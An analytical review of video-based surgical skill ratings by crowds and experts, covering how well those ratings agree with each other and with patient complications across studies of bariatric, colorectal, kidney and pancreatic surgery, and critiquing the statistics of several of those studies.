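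Crowds have done fairly well at rating people who are closer in skill. *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills* (2016), a different paper despite the title, used 21 clips of seven surgical interns practicing keyhole tasks. The crowd's scores correlated at 0.78 with those of six faculty experts, although the experts agreed only moderately among themselves (Krippendorff's alpha 0.55). Ghani, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring to Improve*, found the same correlation between crowd and peer scores for 12 practicing surgeons in Michigan who remove prostates with a robot. The crowd and peers agreed best about which surgeons ranked lowest. The review *Crowdsourcing in health and medical research* counted 17 studies of crowds judging surgical skill, 16 of them favorable, but rated the evidence for agreement with experts as low quality.

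One of the clearest failures of crowd scoring came from kidney stone surgery. In *Crowdsourced Assessment of Ureteroscopy with Laser Lithotripsy Video Feed Does Not Correlate*, Conti and Brubaker collected 30 videos of operations in which the surgeon passes a thin flexible scope up to the kidney, breaks the stone with a laser and removes the pieces. Residents in their second to sixth years handled the scope. Through C-SATS, 487 crowd workers reviewed the videos 2,488 times on a seven-item scale. Their scores correlated poorly with those of five expert urologists on every item except stone retrieval, where the correlation was 0.60.

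The crowd also gave lower scores to more senior residents, with a correlation of −0.44. Two possible explanations in the paper are that advanced trainees moved the scope faster, which the crowd took for erratic handling, and that junior residents had more coaching. But the experts barely agreed with each other either. Their ICC was below 0.30 on every item and practically zero for the total, so no crowd could have matched their scores well.

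*Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023) offers a better comparison. Experts scored eight keyhole removals of the esophagus twice. They rated 64 short clips with GOALS, the general scale for keyhole surgery, and the full recordings with a rubric written for the operation. The two sets of totals correlated at 0.76, though this isn't independent confirmation because the same experts gave both. The crowd's GOALS totals correlated with the experts' detailed scores at only 0.19. Ketel and colleagues think the operation is probably too difficult for laypeople to judge.

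Crowd scores also bunch together more than expert scores:

| Study | Rubric | Range of expert scores | Range of crowd scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holst and colleagues | GEARS, 5 to 25 | 9.0 to 18.7 | 15.1 to 21.5 |
| Ghani and colleagues | GEARS | 15.8 to 21.7 | 19.2 to 20.9 |
| Ketel and colleagues | GOALS, 4 to 20 | 7.5 to 19.5 | 12.8 to 15.6 |
| Conti and Brubaker | Scope-handling scale, up to 35 | 17.0 to 33.0 | 23.3 to 27.0 |

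Averaging explains part of this gap. Ketel and colleagues had two experts per clip and more than 30 crowd workers, and an average of two scores varies more by chance than an average of 30. That explains little of the gap in the Michigan study, where each surgeon's peer score was based on about 29 ratings. More likely, many crowd workers give most videos the same decent score. If half of them did so and the other half judged perfectly, the range of the averages would halve but the ranking would stay the same. A crowd's scores can therefore correlate well with experts' scores and still differ little from one surgeon to the next.

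### The 2025 study of C-SATS

*Evaluating the evaluators* describes a test of the commercial service itself, which by then used trained reviewers who were medical personnel but not experts. The researchers wanted to learn how many robotic operations a surgeon needs before becoming proficient. They recruited 48 surgeons, from residents in their fourth and fifth years to surgeons in practice, who submitted 70 videos of themselves removing a gallbladder or repairing a groin hernia. The reviewers did not know who was operating. They used five GEARS items, for a maximum of 25, and produced these averages:

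| Operation | Residents and fellows | Practicing surgeons | Fewer than 50 such operations | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 20.21 | 20.25 | 20.16 | 20.33 |
| Hernia repair | 20.45 | 20.46 | 20.35 | 20.49 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the groups also scored similarly on each item at each step of the operation. The standard deviation across all participants was below 0.5, so most surgeons' scores were within about one point of each other.

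Scores rose with the number of operations surgeons reported having done, with correlations of 0.65 for gallbladders and 0.54 for hernias. Experienced surgeons accounted for these correlations. Among practicing surgeons with more than 50 operations, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.68, although the p-value for the first implies a group of only about ten people. The correlations were weaker among residents and fellows (0.39 and 0.22) and among everyone with fewer than 50 operations (0.14 and 0.21), and none of these was statistically significant. The researchers point out that such scores would be most useful for trainees. They doubt that differences this small mean much in practice, even for experienced surgeons.

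They suggest that GEARS may have a ceiling effect, meaning that good performances crowd together at the top of the scale, or may be insensitive to early learning. "Ceiling" is a loose term here, because the average of 20.2 is only about 4 per item, and hardly anyone can have come close to the maximum of 25. The reviewers seem to have settled on 4, a score that the rubric doesn't describe.

Another of their explanations is that GEARS leaves out steps specific to the operation. In a gallbladder removal, the most important is the "critical view of safety". Before cutting anything, the surgeon clears away tissue until certain which duct and artery lead to the gallbladder, because cutting the main bile duct by mistake can be disastrous. Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, had crowd workers and experts judge both this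 view and general technique. Both groups put the same 16 videos in the top class for technique, but only two of those (12.5 percent) showed a satisfactory view.

Some of the other 14 surgeons may have shown the view earlier, since the clips lasted at most a minute and ended at the first cut or clip. Over all the videos that the experts rated, their scores for technique and for the view correlated at 0.71, so general technique was still informative. But when Deal and colleagues gave the crowd a tutorial and asked about the view itself, the crowd's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.89, which suggests that laypeople could judge this safety step when asked about it.

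The residents and the practicing surgeons may also have been about equally good at these operations. They took similar times (a median of 36 minutes against 32 for gallbladders, and 50 against 53.5 for hernias), most participants had completed formal robotic training, and all of them chose which video to send. Without patient outcomes or another measure of skill, we can't tell whether the groups were equally skilled or the rubric failed to detect a difference.

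C-SATS did not share its reliability data but told the researchers that the figure was above 0.9. That would be remarkable for these videos. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, even a reliability of 0.9 would require each score to have a standard error of about 0.16 points. Individual crowd workers in Holst and colleagues' study rated the same video with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so that precision would take more than 600 of them. Trained reviewers are probably more consistent. The company may also have calculated its figure from a more varied set of videos, which would make high reliability much easier to reach.

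### Experience as a stand-in for skill

Even a clear gap between novices and experts is weak evidence that a rubric measures what it should. Cook and Hatala imagine a suturing test that measures only sterile technique. Attending physicians would outscore medical students on it, and the researchers would conclude that the test was a valid measure of suturing. *Learning to diagnose collaboratively*, a study of a simulation for medical students, notes that a critic called this problem the "grey hair index", because experts and novices also differ in hair color. In Aghazadeh and colleagues' study, the experts had a median age of 42.5 and the novices 30, so grey hair might also have separated the two groups without measuring robotic skill.

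In surgery, style is the more serious alternative to skill as an explanation for why experts outscore novices. Surgeons become quicker and more fluid with practice, whether or not this makes operations safer, so a rubric that rewards speed and fluidity will pass a known-groups test either way. The test can also influence what a rubric contains. *Simulation Training in Video-Assisted and Robotic-Assisted Cardiac Surgery* reports that depth perception was dropped from the modified GEARS because trainees and consultants scored alike on it. Dropping items for this reason makes a rubric track experience more closely, but it may also remove something that matters to patients.

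Judging scores by experience can also make valid scores look wrong. The expert scores that Ketel and colleagues collected were unrelated to how many of these operations the surgical team had done, which counts as a failure in a known-groups test. Yet higher scores went with less blood loss (a correlation of −0.81). This result is very uncertain because it comes from only eight operations, and the raters could see bleeding on the video. Still, it is possible that the experts were right about the surgery and that experience was the poor measure.

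Researchers still use this design to test automated measures. In *RAUL*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the path of a scope through model kidneys from video alone. Five residents with more than 100 cases moved the scope faster, more smoothly and more directly than five with fewer than 100, and the p-values for smoothness were below one in a million. But those p-values treat 98 recordings as if each came from a different person. If each person is counted once, with five in each group, the same test cannot give a p-value below 0.008. Li and colleagues say that differences between individuals made it hard to go beyond comparing two groups.

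A training program mostly needs to compare people at the same stage, and a few studies have examined such comparisons. In *Validation of an objective structured assessment of technical skill for surgical residents* (1996), surgical faculty at the University of Toronto ranked six third-year and six fifth-year residents within each year. The rankings generally matched OSATS marks well for the fifth-year residents and poorly for the third-year residents. The paper does not settle whether the examination or the faculty rankings caused the poor match, and groups of six could differ this much by chance.

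A later Toronto study, *Passing a Technical Skills Examination in the First Year of Surgical Residency* (2017), has a larger sample of 133 first-year residents, who took an eight-station OSATS examination between 2002 and 2012. It reports that passing the examination can predict later performance. The comparison is also better, because the residents were all in their first year and differences in seniority can't explain the result.

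## Studies in which better-rated surgeons had fewer complications

Comparing scores with patients' outcomes is a stronger test of a rubric than comparing novices with experts, because it doesn't assume that senior surgeons are safer. Several research groups have linked video scores to hospital records and found that higher scores went with fewer complications. Some rated one video from each surgeon and compared the rating with the outcomes of all that surgeon's patients, while others rated a video of each patient's operation and compared the rating with that patient's outcome.

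### Gastric bypass in Michigan

Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, studied 20 Michigan surgeons who perform keyhole gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation that makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the small bowel. Each surgeon submitted one video of a typical operation. At least ten other surgeons scored each video from 1 to 5 on items such as gentleness, instrument handling and flow, without knowing who was operating. A 1 meant the skill of a chief resident, a senior trainee, and a 5 meant that of a master surgeon (Medical Xpress, *Skill ratings predict which surgeons perform safer surgeries*, 2013). The surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8.

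The researchers then took results for 10,343 patients from an audited registry and adjusted them for differences between patients. They compared the quarter of surgeons with the lowest ratings to the quarter with the highest, which means five surgeons in each group:

| Result | Lowest-rated quarter | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Another operation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
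| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Operating time | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

About one more patient in every 11 had a complication in the lowest-rated group than in the highest-rated group. The death rates are much less certain because so few patients died. Even if each group had treated a quarter of all the patients, the rates would mean about seven deaths in the lowest-rated group and one in the highest.

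The highest-rated surgeons also did an average of 157 gastric bypasses a year, while the lowest-rated did 53, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In weight-loss surgery, skill matters. A lot* (2013). If practice makes surgeons more skillful and skill prevents complications, the ratings measured what they were supposed to measure. But a busy surgeon may also work with nurses who see the operation every week and notice trouble sooner, which would help patients whatever the surgeon's technique. Seniority is a less likely explanation, because the best-rated surgeons had not necessarily been in practice longest.

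The study can't show whether speed itself makes surgery safer, because the same few surgeons were both quick and highly rated. The lowest-rated surgeons took 40 percent longer than the highest-rated, and the raters were scoring economy of movement and smooth progress, so fast surgeons probably gained marks for being fast. That may have been fair, since long operations carry a higher risk of infections and blood clots, according to Medical Xpress. But quick surgeons may be safer only because they tend to be good at other things.

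In *Technical Skill and Surgical Outcomes*, an interview with Reames (2013), Birkmeyer left open how far the result would extend to other specialties. *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter to the journal, argued that it might not hold for other types of surgery, because the technique for a gastric bypass is fairly standard. The result also concerns early complications, and a later study of gastric bypass patients found no link between the surgeons' scores and the patients' weight loss.

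### Bowel surgery in Illinois

Researchers in Illinois published a similar study in 2020 on colectomy, the removal of part of the large bowel. Seventeen surgeons from 11 hospitals each submitted a video of one keyhole operation, and at least ten peers and two experts scored it. Average scores ranged from 2.8 to 4.6. After risk adjustment, complications followed 15.5 percent of colectomies by the five highest-rated surgeons and 20.6 percent of those by the four lowest-rated. Across all 17 surgeons, scores and complication rates had a rank correlation of −0.54, though with so few surgeons the true correlation could be much weaker.

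The researchers also estimated that the scores accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in adjusted complication rates between the 17 surgeons. This doesn't mean that technique explains a quarter of why one patient has a complication and another doesn't, since many of the reasons have to do with the patient's health.

The 20.6 percent rate for the four lowest-rated surgeons is based on very few patients. They did 26 colectomies between them in two and a half years of records, so that rate would be about five people. The five highest-rated surgeons did 642. The researchers used a statistical model that drew on 43,841 operations across the Illinois program and pulled the rates of surgeons with few cases toward the average, so the 20.6 percent is partly an estimate from the model. The two groups also differed greatly in experience, with the lowest-rated surgeons averaging fewer than three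 colectomies a year and the highest-rated about 51.

The comparison is more reliable for all types of operation combined, because the lowest-rated group had 505 cases. That group had a complication rate of 9.4 percent, compared with 6.9 percent for the highest-rated group. The researchers take this as a sign that skill in one operation carries over to others. It could equally mean that the highly rated surgeons worked in better hospitals. Some scores may also have described the wrong person, because the surgeon under review was not the primary operator in five of the 17 videos.

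The Illinois researchers included a check for such explanations. If highly rated surgeons merely had healthier patients or better-run wards, their patients should have fewer complications of all kinds, including heart attacks and others that have little to do with technique. If the difference came from technique, it should appear mainly in technical complications. The researchers therefore chose in advance a set of skill-related outcomes, including bleeding, repeat operations and reopened wounds, and a set of skill-unrelated outcomes as a control.

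| Colectomy outcomes | Lowest-rated surgeons | Highest-rated surgeons | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-related | 29.5% | 22.9% | 0.08 |
| Skill-unrelated | 24.3% | 21.5% | 0.55 |

The skill-related complications differed more than the others, as expected if technique matters, but neither difference was statistically significant. Across all 17 surgeons, the scores had a correlation of −0.51 with skill-related complications and −0.20 with the others. Only the −0.51 was significant, but that doesn't establish that the two correlations differ.

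The control has two problems. The "unrelated" complications include sepsis, which can start with a leak where the surgeon joined the bowel. The researchers also describe the unrelated complications as a subset of "any complication", yet among the lowest-rated surgeons they report a rate of 24.3 percent for the subset and 20.6 percent for the whole. A subset can't be more common than the whole, so either the figures contain a mistake or the description leaves something out.

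### Kidney tumors in Michigan

In *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024) studied an operation that removes a kidney tumor and leaves the rest of the kidney. They cut 28 videos from 11 surgeons into clips of six steps, and at least three peers scored each clip. They compared the average scores of ten of these surgeons with the outcomes of 569 patients.

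On most measures, patients of higher-scoring surgeons did better. For each extra point in a surgeon's score, the rate of positive margins was 8.2 percentage points lower. A positive margin means cancer cells were found at the edge of the removed tissue, so some tumor may remain in the body. The readmission rate was 5.7 percentage points lower, and the share of patients who stayed in the hospital more than three days was 6.8 percentage points lower. The study included only ten surgeons, so these estimates are less certain than the paper's narrow confidence intervals suggest.

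In two results, surgeons with higher scores did worse. During the operation, the surgeon clamps the kidney's blood supply, and a long interruption can damage the kidney. For each extra point in a surgeon's score, the clamp was 9.4 percentage points more likely to stay on for over 30 minutes. Surgeons who scored higher on the opening step, exposing the kidney, also had worse results.

Wang and colleagues suggest that better surgeons may receive harder cases, and that trainees may do more of the opening step. Their risk adjustment included tumor size and a standard measure of difficulty, but the difficulty measure was missing for 181 of the 569 patients, so harder cases could well explain some of the extra clamp time. Careful surgeons may also take longer to cut out the tumor and be more likely to remove all of it. Their high scores would then reflect a choice that makes complete removal more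 likely but carries the risk of longer clamping.

### Scoring the join that can leak

Zwart and colleagues scored the stitching of bile duct joins and compared the scores with whether those same joins later leaked. A score for one gastric bypass, by contrast, gives only limited evidence about what happened in a surgeon's other operations. Serious leaks followed 5.1 percent of joins with an OSATS total above 21 and 12.5 percent of those at 21 or below. Four of the five leaks that needed another operation were in the lower-scoring group, although it contained only a quarter of the patients.

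Speed doesn't explain this result. The median suturing time was 28 minutes for the higher-scoring joins and 30 minutes for the lower-scoring ones, and the whole step took a median of 38 minutes in both groups. The grader may still have rewarded other aspects of style, such as fluid movement.

Zwart and colleagues report a p-value of 0.013, but their published counts (10 leaks in 195 joins against 8 in 64) provide weaker evidence than that. A chi-square test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.04 uncorrected, and about 0.08 with a common correction for small samples. If one of those eight leaks had not occurred, the uncorrected p-value would have been 0.10.

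The researchers also tried several cutoffs and kept 21 because it showed the largest effect on leaks. Choosing a cutoff this way tends to exaggerate the difference, and the p-value wasn't corrected for trying several. Leak rates differed significantly at several other cutoffs, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on 21, but a gap this large might not appear in new patients. The result held after adjustment for eight other factors, such as suture type and hospital type, but 18 leaks are far too few to adjust reliably for that many.

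The same paper reports that leaks became less common after a surgeon's first 19 operations, with a p-value of 0.040. This mismatch is worse, because the counts (10 leaks in 116 joins before that point and 8 in 143 after) give a p-value of about 0.34.

Another weakness is that the two graders barely agreed. On the 65 joins that both scored, their total scores had a rank correlation of 0.26, and their gentleness scores only 0.07. Random disagreement usually makes a link with outcomes harder to detect rather than creating a false one, so this doesn't invalidate the finding. But a hospital that adopted 21 as a pass mark would have little reason to expect a 21 from its own grader to mean the same thing.

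### Two more joins from the same program

The surgeon also has to join the remaining pancreas to the bowel, and leaks from that join are more common. In an earlier study from the same Dutch training program, *Video Grading of Pancreatic Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy* (van den Broek, Zwart and colleagues, 2023), two graders scored all 153 joins, and their totals were added for a maximum of 60. Of the 77 joins that scored below 49, 27 leaked. That is 35 percent, more than twice the 15.8 percent rate among joins with higher scores. The paper's abstract gives 43.6 percent for scores below 49, but that is the rate for only the second-lowest quarter of joins.

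The lowest-scoring quarter of joins leaked less often than the next quarter, at 26 percent compared with 44 percent. Each quarter had fewer than 40 joins, so chance could easily account for the difference, but it complicates treating a lower score as a higher risk. Speed is also harder to rule out here, because the best-scoring quarter of joins took a median of 39 minutes and the worst-scoring quarter took 54.

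Zwart, van den Broek and colleagues (2025), in *Video Assessment of Surgical Performance in Robotic Gastroenterostomy During Pancreatoduodenectomy*, examined 192 joins between the stomach and the bowel. The complication they studied was delayed emptying, in which the stomach recovers so slowly that the patient may need a feeding or drainage tube for more than a week. It affected 11.3 percent of patients whose join scored above 25 out of 30 and 28.1 percent of the rest. Suturing times were again almost the same.

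This study also tested each OSATS item separately using the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient without the complication had a better-scoring join than a randomly chosen patient with it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.72 for gentleness and 0.67 for the total score. Instrument handling and tissue exposure also predicted delayed emptying, but "time and motion" and "flow of operation" did not do so significantly. The best predictor was the item most closely tied to harm, which is encouraging for anyone worried that raters reward style. The result needs to be replicated, though, because an additional grader's scores correlated at only 0.21 with the main grader's.

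The researchers also checked whether scores for the stomach join predicted complications that this join shouldn't cause. The scores did not predict leaks from the pancreas or major complications in general, which suggests that they measured something specific to the stomach join. But they did predict bile leaks, which come from a different join. Perhaps a surgeon who sews one join well on a given day also sews the next well, or perhaps some patients are harder to operate on throughout.

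### Volunteers and their chosen videos

The Michigan and Illinois studies depended on surgeons who were willing to let their peers judge them. The Los Angeles Times reports that only 20 of the 63 surgeons doing gastric bypass in Michigan took part. Birkmeyer told Reames that getting surgeons to participate was the hardest part of the study, and he credited years of earlier work with them for its success. Fourteen surgeons from a program with more than 150 urologists volunteered for the kidney study.

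If weaker surgeons don't take part, the scores will cover a narrower range, and a real link with complications will look weaker than it is. Surgeons also chose which operation to submit. The researchers asked for a representative case, but a surgeon could have sent an unusually good one. If everyone did this, the videos would show surgeons' best work rather than the care their patients usually get.

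Letting surgeons choose which video to submit can also make the link between ratings and complications look stronger. A surgeon who does 157 operations a year has about three times as many to choose from as one who does 53, so the busier surgeon's best video will tend to be slightly better even if the two are equally skilled. If busy surgeons also have fewer complications because their teams are experienced, the ratings will appear to predict complications. Conscientiousness could have a similar effect, since a surgeon who chooses a video carefully may also check on patients more carefully after surgery.

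Scoring every case stops surgeons from choosing which videos are rated, but the sample can still be incomplete. The bile duct study began with 367 patients and lost 90 because the recording had failed or the file was corrupted. Another 11 were excluded because the team had switched to open surgery before making the join, and those may well have been difficult cases. The leak rate was 6.9 percent in the remaining patients and about 8 percent in the whole program.

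### What each design can show about cause

The first two rows of the table compare only the top and bottom quarters of surgeons, which produces larger gaps than splitting all cases at a cutoff.

| Study | Videos scored | Surgeons | Complication | Lower scores | Higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birkmeyer and colleagues | One bypass per surgeon | 20 | Any | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Illinois colectomy study | One colectomy per surgeon | 17 | Any | 20.6% | 15.5% |
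| van den Broek and colleagues | Every available pancreas join | 6 | Pancreatic leak | 35% | 16% |
| Zwart and colleagues, bile duct | Every available bile duct join | 9 | Bile leak | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Zwart and colleagues, stomach | Every available stomach join | 8 | Delayed emptying | 28.1% | 11.3% |

Grüter and colleagues list a study of 171 bowel operations that judged each surgeon on two videos. Surgeons who passed had complications in 8.7 percent of their cases, compared with 25 percent for surgeons who failed.

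With one video per surgeon, nearly all the complications happen to patients who are not in the videos. This helps because one difficult patient can't both lower the surgeon's score and raise the complication rate. But surgeons also differ in many ways besides technique, including their hospitals, their teams and how often they do the operation. Adding patients doesn't solve this problem. The 10,343 patients in Michigan made each surgeon's complication rate more precise, but the comparison still involved only 20 surgeons.

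When researchers score every case, they can link a particular piece of sewing to its outcome. The main danger is that a difficult patient may cause both a clumsy-looking operation and a complication, since fragile tissue can tear in any surgeon's hands. The Dutch researchers looked for signs of this and found few. Bile ducts had the same median width in the higher- and lower-scoring groups. A soft pancreas raised the odds of a leak about threefold, but surgeons didn't score noticeably lower when sewing one. Still, a grader watching the video may see difficulties that nobody recorded.

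The grader may also see an early sign of the outcome. The bile duct videos included the gauze test for leaks and any stitches the surgeon added after it. OSATS has no item for this, but a grader who saw bile escape might have given the whole join a lower score. Surgeons revised 44 percent of the lower-scoring joins and 34 percent of the higher-scoring ones. The difference was not significant, and revised joins were not clearly more likely to leak later, so seeing leaks on the video probably explains only a little of the result.

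Other studies that scored individual operations also linked better scores to fewer complications. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a study of 61 keyhole operations to remove all or part of the stomach. An OSATS score of 29 or less was associated with about 6.5 times the odds of a major complication, although the confidence interval was wide (1.6 to 26.4). In another study, of 175 videos of rectal surgery, patients had more early complications when reviewers had counted more errors.

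The most informative comparison would be between high-scoring and low-scoring joins made by the same surgeon, in the same hospital and with the same team. If the low-scoring joins leaked more often, differences between surgeons couldn't be the reason. Eighteen leaks among nine surgeons are too few for this comparison. Researchers would need hundreds of leaks, and they would still have to adjust for some patients being harder to operate on.

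Whether it matters that better technique causes fewer complications depends on how people use the score. A patient choosing between two surgeons can benefit from a score that reliably predicts complications without knowing why it does. A supervisor who tells a trainee to raise a score for gentleness or flow assumes that the change will protect patients, and observational studies can't establish that. To test it, researchers would have to change how surgeons operate and then count the complications. In his 2013 interview with Reames, Birkmeyer said it remained to be seen whether any practical intervention could improve the skill of practicing surgeons.

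## Studies in which ratings and patient outcomes came apart

Other studies found that patients of higher-rated surgeons did no better, or did better on one outcome and worse on another. Some of these studies involved the same Michigan surgeons whose higher ratings had been associated with fewer complications after gastric bypass. Grüter and colleagues found six studies of keyhole surgery that compared a general rating scale with patient outcomes, and the results conflicted. Of the four that used a version of OSATS adapted to weight-loss surgery, one found a link between ratings and leaks, and two found no significant association.

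A rating can measure technique accurately and still fail to predict an outcome, so the negative studies don't show that their raters were rewarding style. The outcome may depend mainly on other things, the study may include too few surgeons or surgeons too similar in skill, or the better surgeons may take the harder patients.

### A year after gastric bypass

Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016), in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, followed up patients of 20 Michigan surgeons whose peers had rated their bypass videos. They had one-year results for 3,631 patients and compared the lowest-rated and highest-rated quarters of surgeons:

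| One year after surgery | Lowest-rated quarter | Highest-rated quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess weight lost | 68.5% | 67.2% | 0.86 |
| Diabetes resolved | 78.8% | 72.8% | 0.01 |
| High blood fats resolved | 63.4% | 52.3% | 0.45 |
| High blood pressure resolved | 45.4% | 47.1% | 0.73 |
| Sleep apnea resolved | 62.0% | 62.6% | 0.77 |

People have this operation to lose weight and get rid of the illnesses that come with obesity, and the ratings predicted neither. Early complications and late weight loss have different causes, though. A badly sewn join can leak within days, but once the join has healed, a patient's weight probably depends more on the new arrangement of the gut and on diet than on how well the surgeon sewed. Scally and colleagues also conclude that other factors may drive the late results. According to the University of Michigan's *Study examines surgical skill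 and weight loss surgery success*, the researchers think skill may still influence patients' satisfaction.

The diabetes result is harder to explain, because it favors the lowest-rated surgeons. If the five outcomes in the table were independent, chance would produce at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower about 5 percent of the time. It is also odd that the 11-point gap for blood fats has a p-value of 0.45 while the 6-point gap for diabetes has one of 0.01, although both compare the same surgeons. With only five surgeons in each group, one surgeon with unusual patients or an unusual way of doing the bypass could shift a group's result. Scally and colleagues did not assess operative technique, which would include choices such as how much bowel to bypass, and a surgeon can make a good choice but carry it out clumsily.

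Technique can matter a year later if the outcome depends directly on the part of the operation that raters scored. In *Surgical Performance Metrics for 1-Year Patient-Reported Outcomes After Radical Prostatectomy*, Heard, Ghaffar and colleagues (2025) studied the step of a prostate removal in which the surgeon frees the nerves needed for erections. Raters labeled nearly 81,000 movements in videos of 157 operations by 28 surgeons. After 12 months, 53 of the patients had recovered erectile function. Patients were more likely to recover if the surgeon had mostly peeled and pushed the tissue away, and less likely if the surgeon had often grabbed the nerve bundle or used heated instruments on it. After adjustment for other factors, each 10-point rise in the percentage of peeling and pushing movements was associated with 66 percent higher odds of recovery. Higher scores for tissue handling were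 also associated with recovery in an unadjusted comparison.

### From bypass to sleeve gastrectomy

A sleeve gastrectomy removes most of the stomach without rerouting the bowel, so the surgeon has no bowel joins to sew. Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, found that ratings of 20 surgeons' bypass videos did not predict how their sleeve patients did. Complications followed 5.7 percent of sleeve operations by the five top-rated surgeons, 6.4 percent of those by the middle ten and 5.5 percent by the bottom five. Reoperations, readmissions and emergency visits were also unrelated to the ratings. Skill in bypass surgery apparently didn't carry over to sleeve surgery here, although the Illinois researchers had suggested that skill in one operation carries over to others.

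The top-rated bypass surgeons were still faster at sleeve gastrectomy, averaging 76 minutes compared with 88 for the bottom group. This is roughly what we would expect if raters had been rewarding speed, which a surgeon carries from one operation to the next, and if speed did little to improve safety.

The same result also suggests that the bypass ratings reflected something about how these surgeons performed a bypass, not just their style. The top-rated surgeons did 240 weight-loss operations a year and the bottom-rated did 105, so their bypass patients might have had fewer complications because of practiced nurses and attentive wards. But the same nurses and wards presumably looked after the top-rated surgeons' sleeve patients too, and those patients had no fewer complications than the bottom-rated surgeons' sleeve patients. This argument isn't conclusive, because the sleeve is a simpler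 operation and leaves a good team fewer complications to prevent.

A later study rated videos of the sleeve operation itself. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, had 25 surgeons each submit one. The ratings, from 2.73 to 4.60, had a correlation of 0.213 with complication rates after risk adjustment. A positive correlation means that higher-rated surgeons had slightly more complications, but with a p-value of 0.303 it could easily be chance. Some specific complications were less common among patients of higher-rated surgeons:

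| Sleeve gastrectomy | Lower-rated surgeons | Higher-rated surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | 0.30% | 0.13% |
| Bleeding | 1.27% | 0.85% |
| Another operation | 0.92% | 0.24% |
| Operating time | 82 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Sleeve operations per year | 73 | 224 |

The gap in reoperations is about one fewer for every 150 patients. That reduction is worthwhile because a second operation is serious, but a hospital that looked only at the overall complication rate would not notice it. The correlation also weights all surgeons equally, while the percentages pool patients and so give more weight to surgeons with more patients.

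Choice of technique may explain part of the difference in bleeding. Among the top quarter of surgeons, 83 percent reinforced the line of staples that closes the stomach, a step called buttressing, and 83 percent checked the stomach from inside with a scope during the operation. Nobody in the bottom quarter did either. A surgeon could adopt both steps without becoming more skillful. But it is uncertain whether buttressing helps. In a third Michigan study, *Assessing variation in technique for sleeve gastrectomy based on outcomes of surgeons* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019), surgeons with the highest leak rates buttressed more often than those with the lowest, 86 percent against 40 percent.

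That study also ranked 30 surgeons twice, by how few complications their patients had and by how much weight their patients lost. The two rankings were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.063. If two outcomes are unrelated, a score that tracks one perfectly is useless for predicting the other. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a rating predicts "outcomes" without naming one, and a rating's failure to predict weight loss is little evidence of whether it measures safe operating.

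### Complex robotic operations

Favazza and colleagues studied a wider mix of operations. They collected GEARS scores for 164 patients who had robotic surgery on the esophagus, stomach, pancreas, liver or bile ducts at four hospitals. The scores averaged 19.9 out of 25, with a standard deviation of only 0.86. Eighty-five patients had at least one complication, and about 20 had a severe one.

The researchers had expected higher scores to go with fewer complications. Instead, each extra GEARS point was associated with 1.22 times the odds of a complication. The confidence interval was 0.81 to 1.84, so the odds could be up to 19 percent lower or 84 percent higher. The result makes a large benefit from one extra point unlikely in patients like these, even though a point is more than a standard deviation in this group. It doesn't rule out a link between GEARS scores and harm.

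None of the five GEARS items predicted complications either, but the model was very unlikely to detect a link even if one existed. For robotic control, the confidence interval for the odds ratio per extra point ran from 0.32 to 37.4. Scores on that item had a standard deviation of 0.2, so one point is five standard deviations. The five items also tend to rise and fall together, which makes it very hard to separate their effects.

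Favazza and colleagues write in their methods section that the model predicts severe complications, but in their results they refer to complications in general. The model almost certainly covers all complications, because only that count of patients fits the published statistics. The paper reports a Nagelkerke R-squared, a measure of how well a model fits, of 0.203. This can be calculated from the model's chi-square (27.054), the total number of patients and the number who had the complication. Using the 85 patients who had any complication gives 0.203, while using the 20 who had a severe one gives 0.29. The complications therefore include pneumonia, readmissions and visits to an emergency department, some of which have little to do with how a surgeon handles the instruments. Whether GEARS predicts severe complications remains open, and 20 cases would have been too few to find out with eleven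 factors in the model.

The operations averaged four and a half hours, but the experts scored short segments of each. *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill*, a study of crowd ratings, suggests that short segments can mislead. It used 56 recordings of robotic operations, half from the top fifth of crowd scores and half from the bottom fifth. When new crowd workers scored only the first minute of each 15-minute recording, 22 of the 56 surgeons moved to the other half of the ranking. If the new scores had been unrelated to the original ones, about 28 would have moved. Experts may do better than crowds, but one bad stitch can cause a leak, and the segments they score may not include it.

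### Long operations and slow surgeons

In Favazza and colleagues' data, the length of the operation predicted complications much better than GEARS did. Each extra minute multiplied the odds of a complication by 1.007, which raises the odds by 52 percent for each extra hour. Complications followed 70 percent of operations lasting at least four and a half hours and 33 percent of shorter ones. Severe complications followed 19 percent of the longer operations and 5 percent of the shorter ones.

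Patients who need long operations tend to be sicker, so the link between duration and complications may not mean that slow surgeons are less safe. In the longer group, 42 percent had received treatment such as chemotherapy before surgery, compared with 11 percent in the shorter group. Trouble during an operation also makes it longer, since a surgeon who causes bleeding has to stop and control it. Among the longer operations, extra minutes did not predict complications, which suggests that part of the overall link came from differences between kinds of operation. The published model has no separate term for the type of operation, so duration may be a proxy for it.

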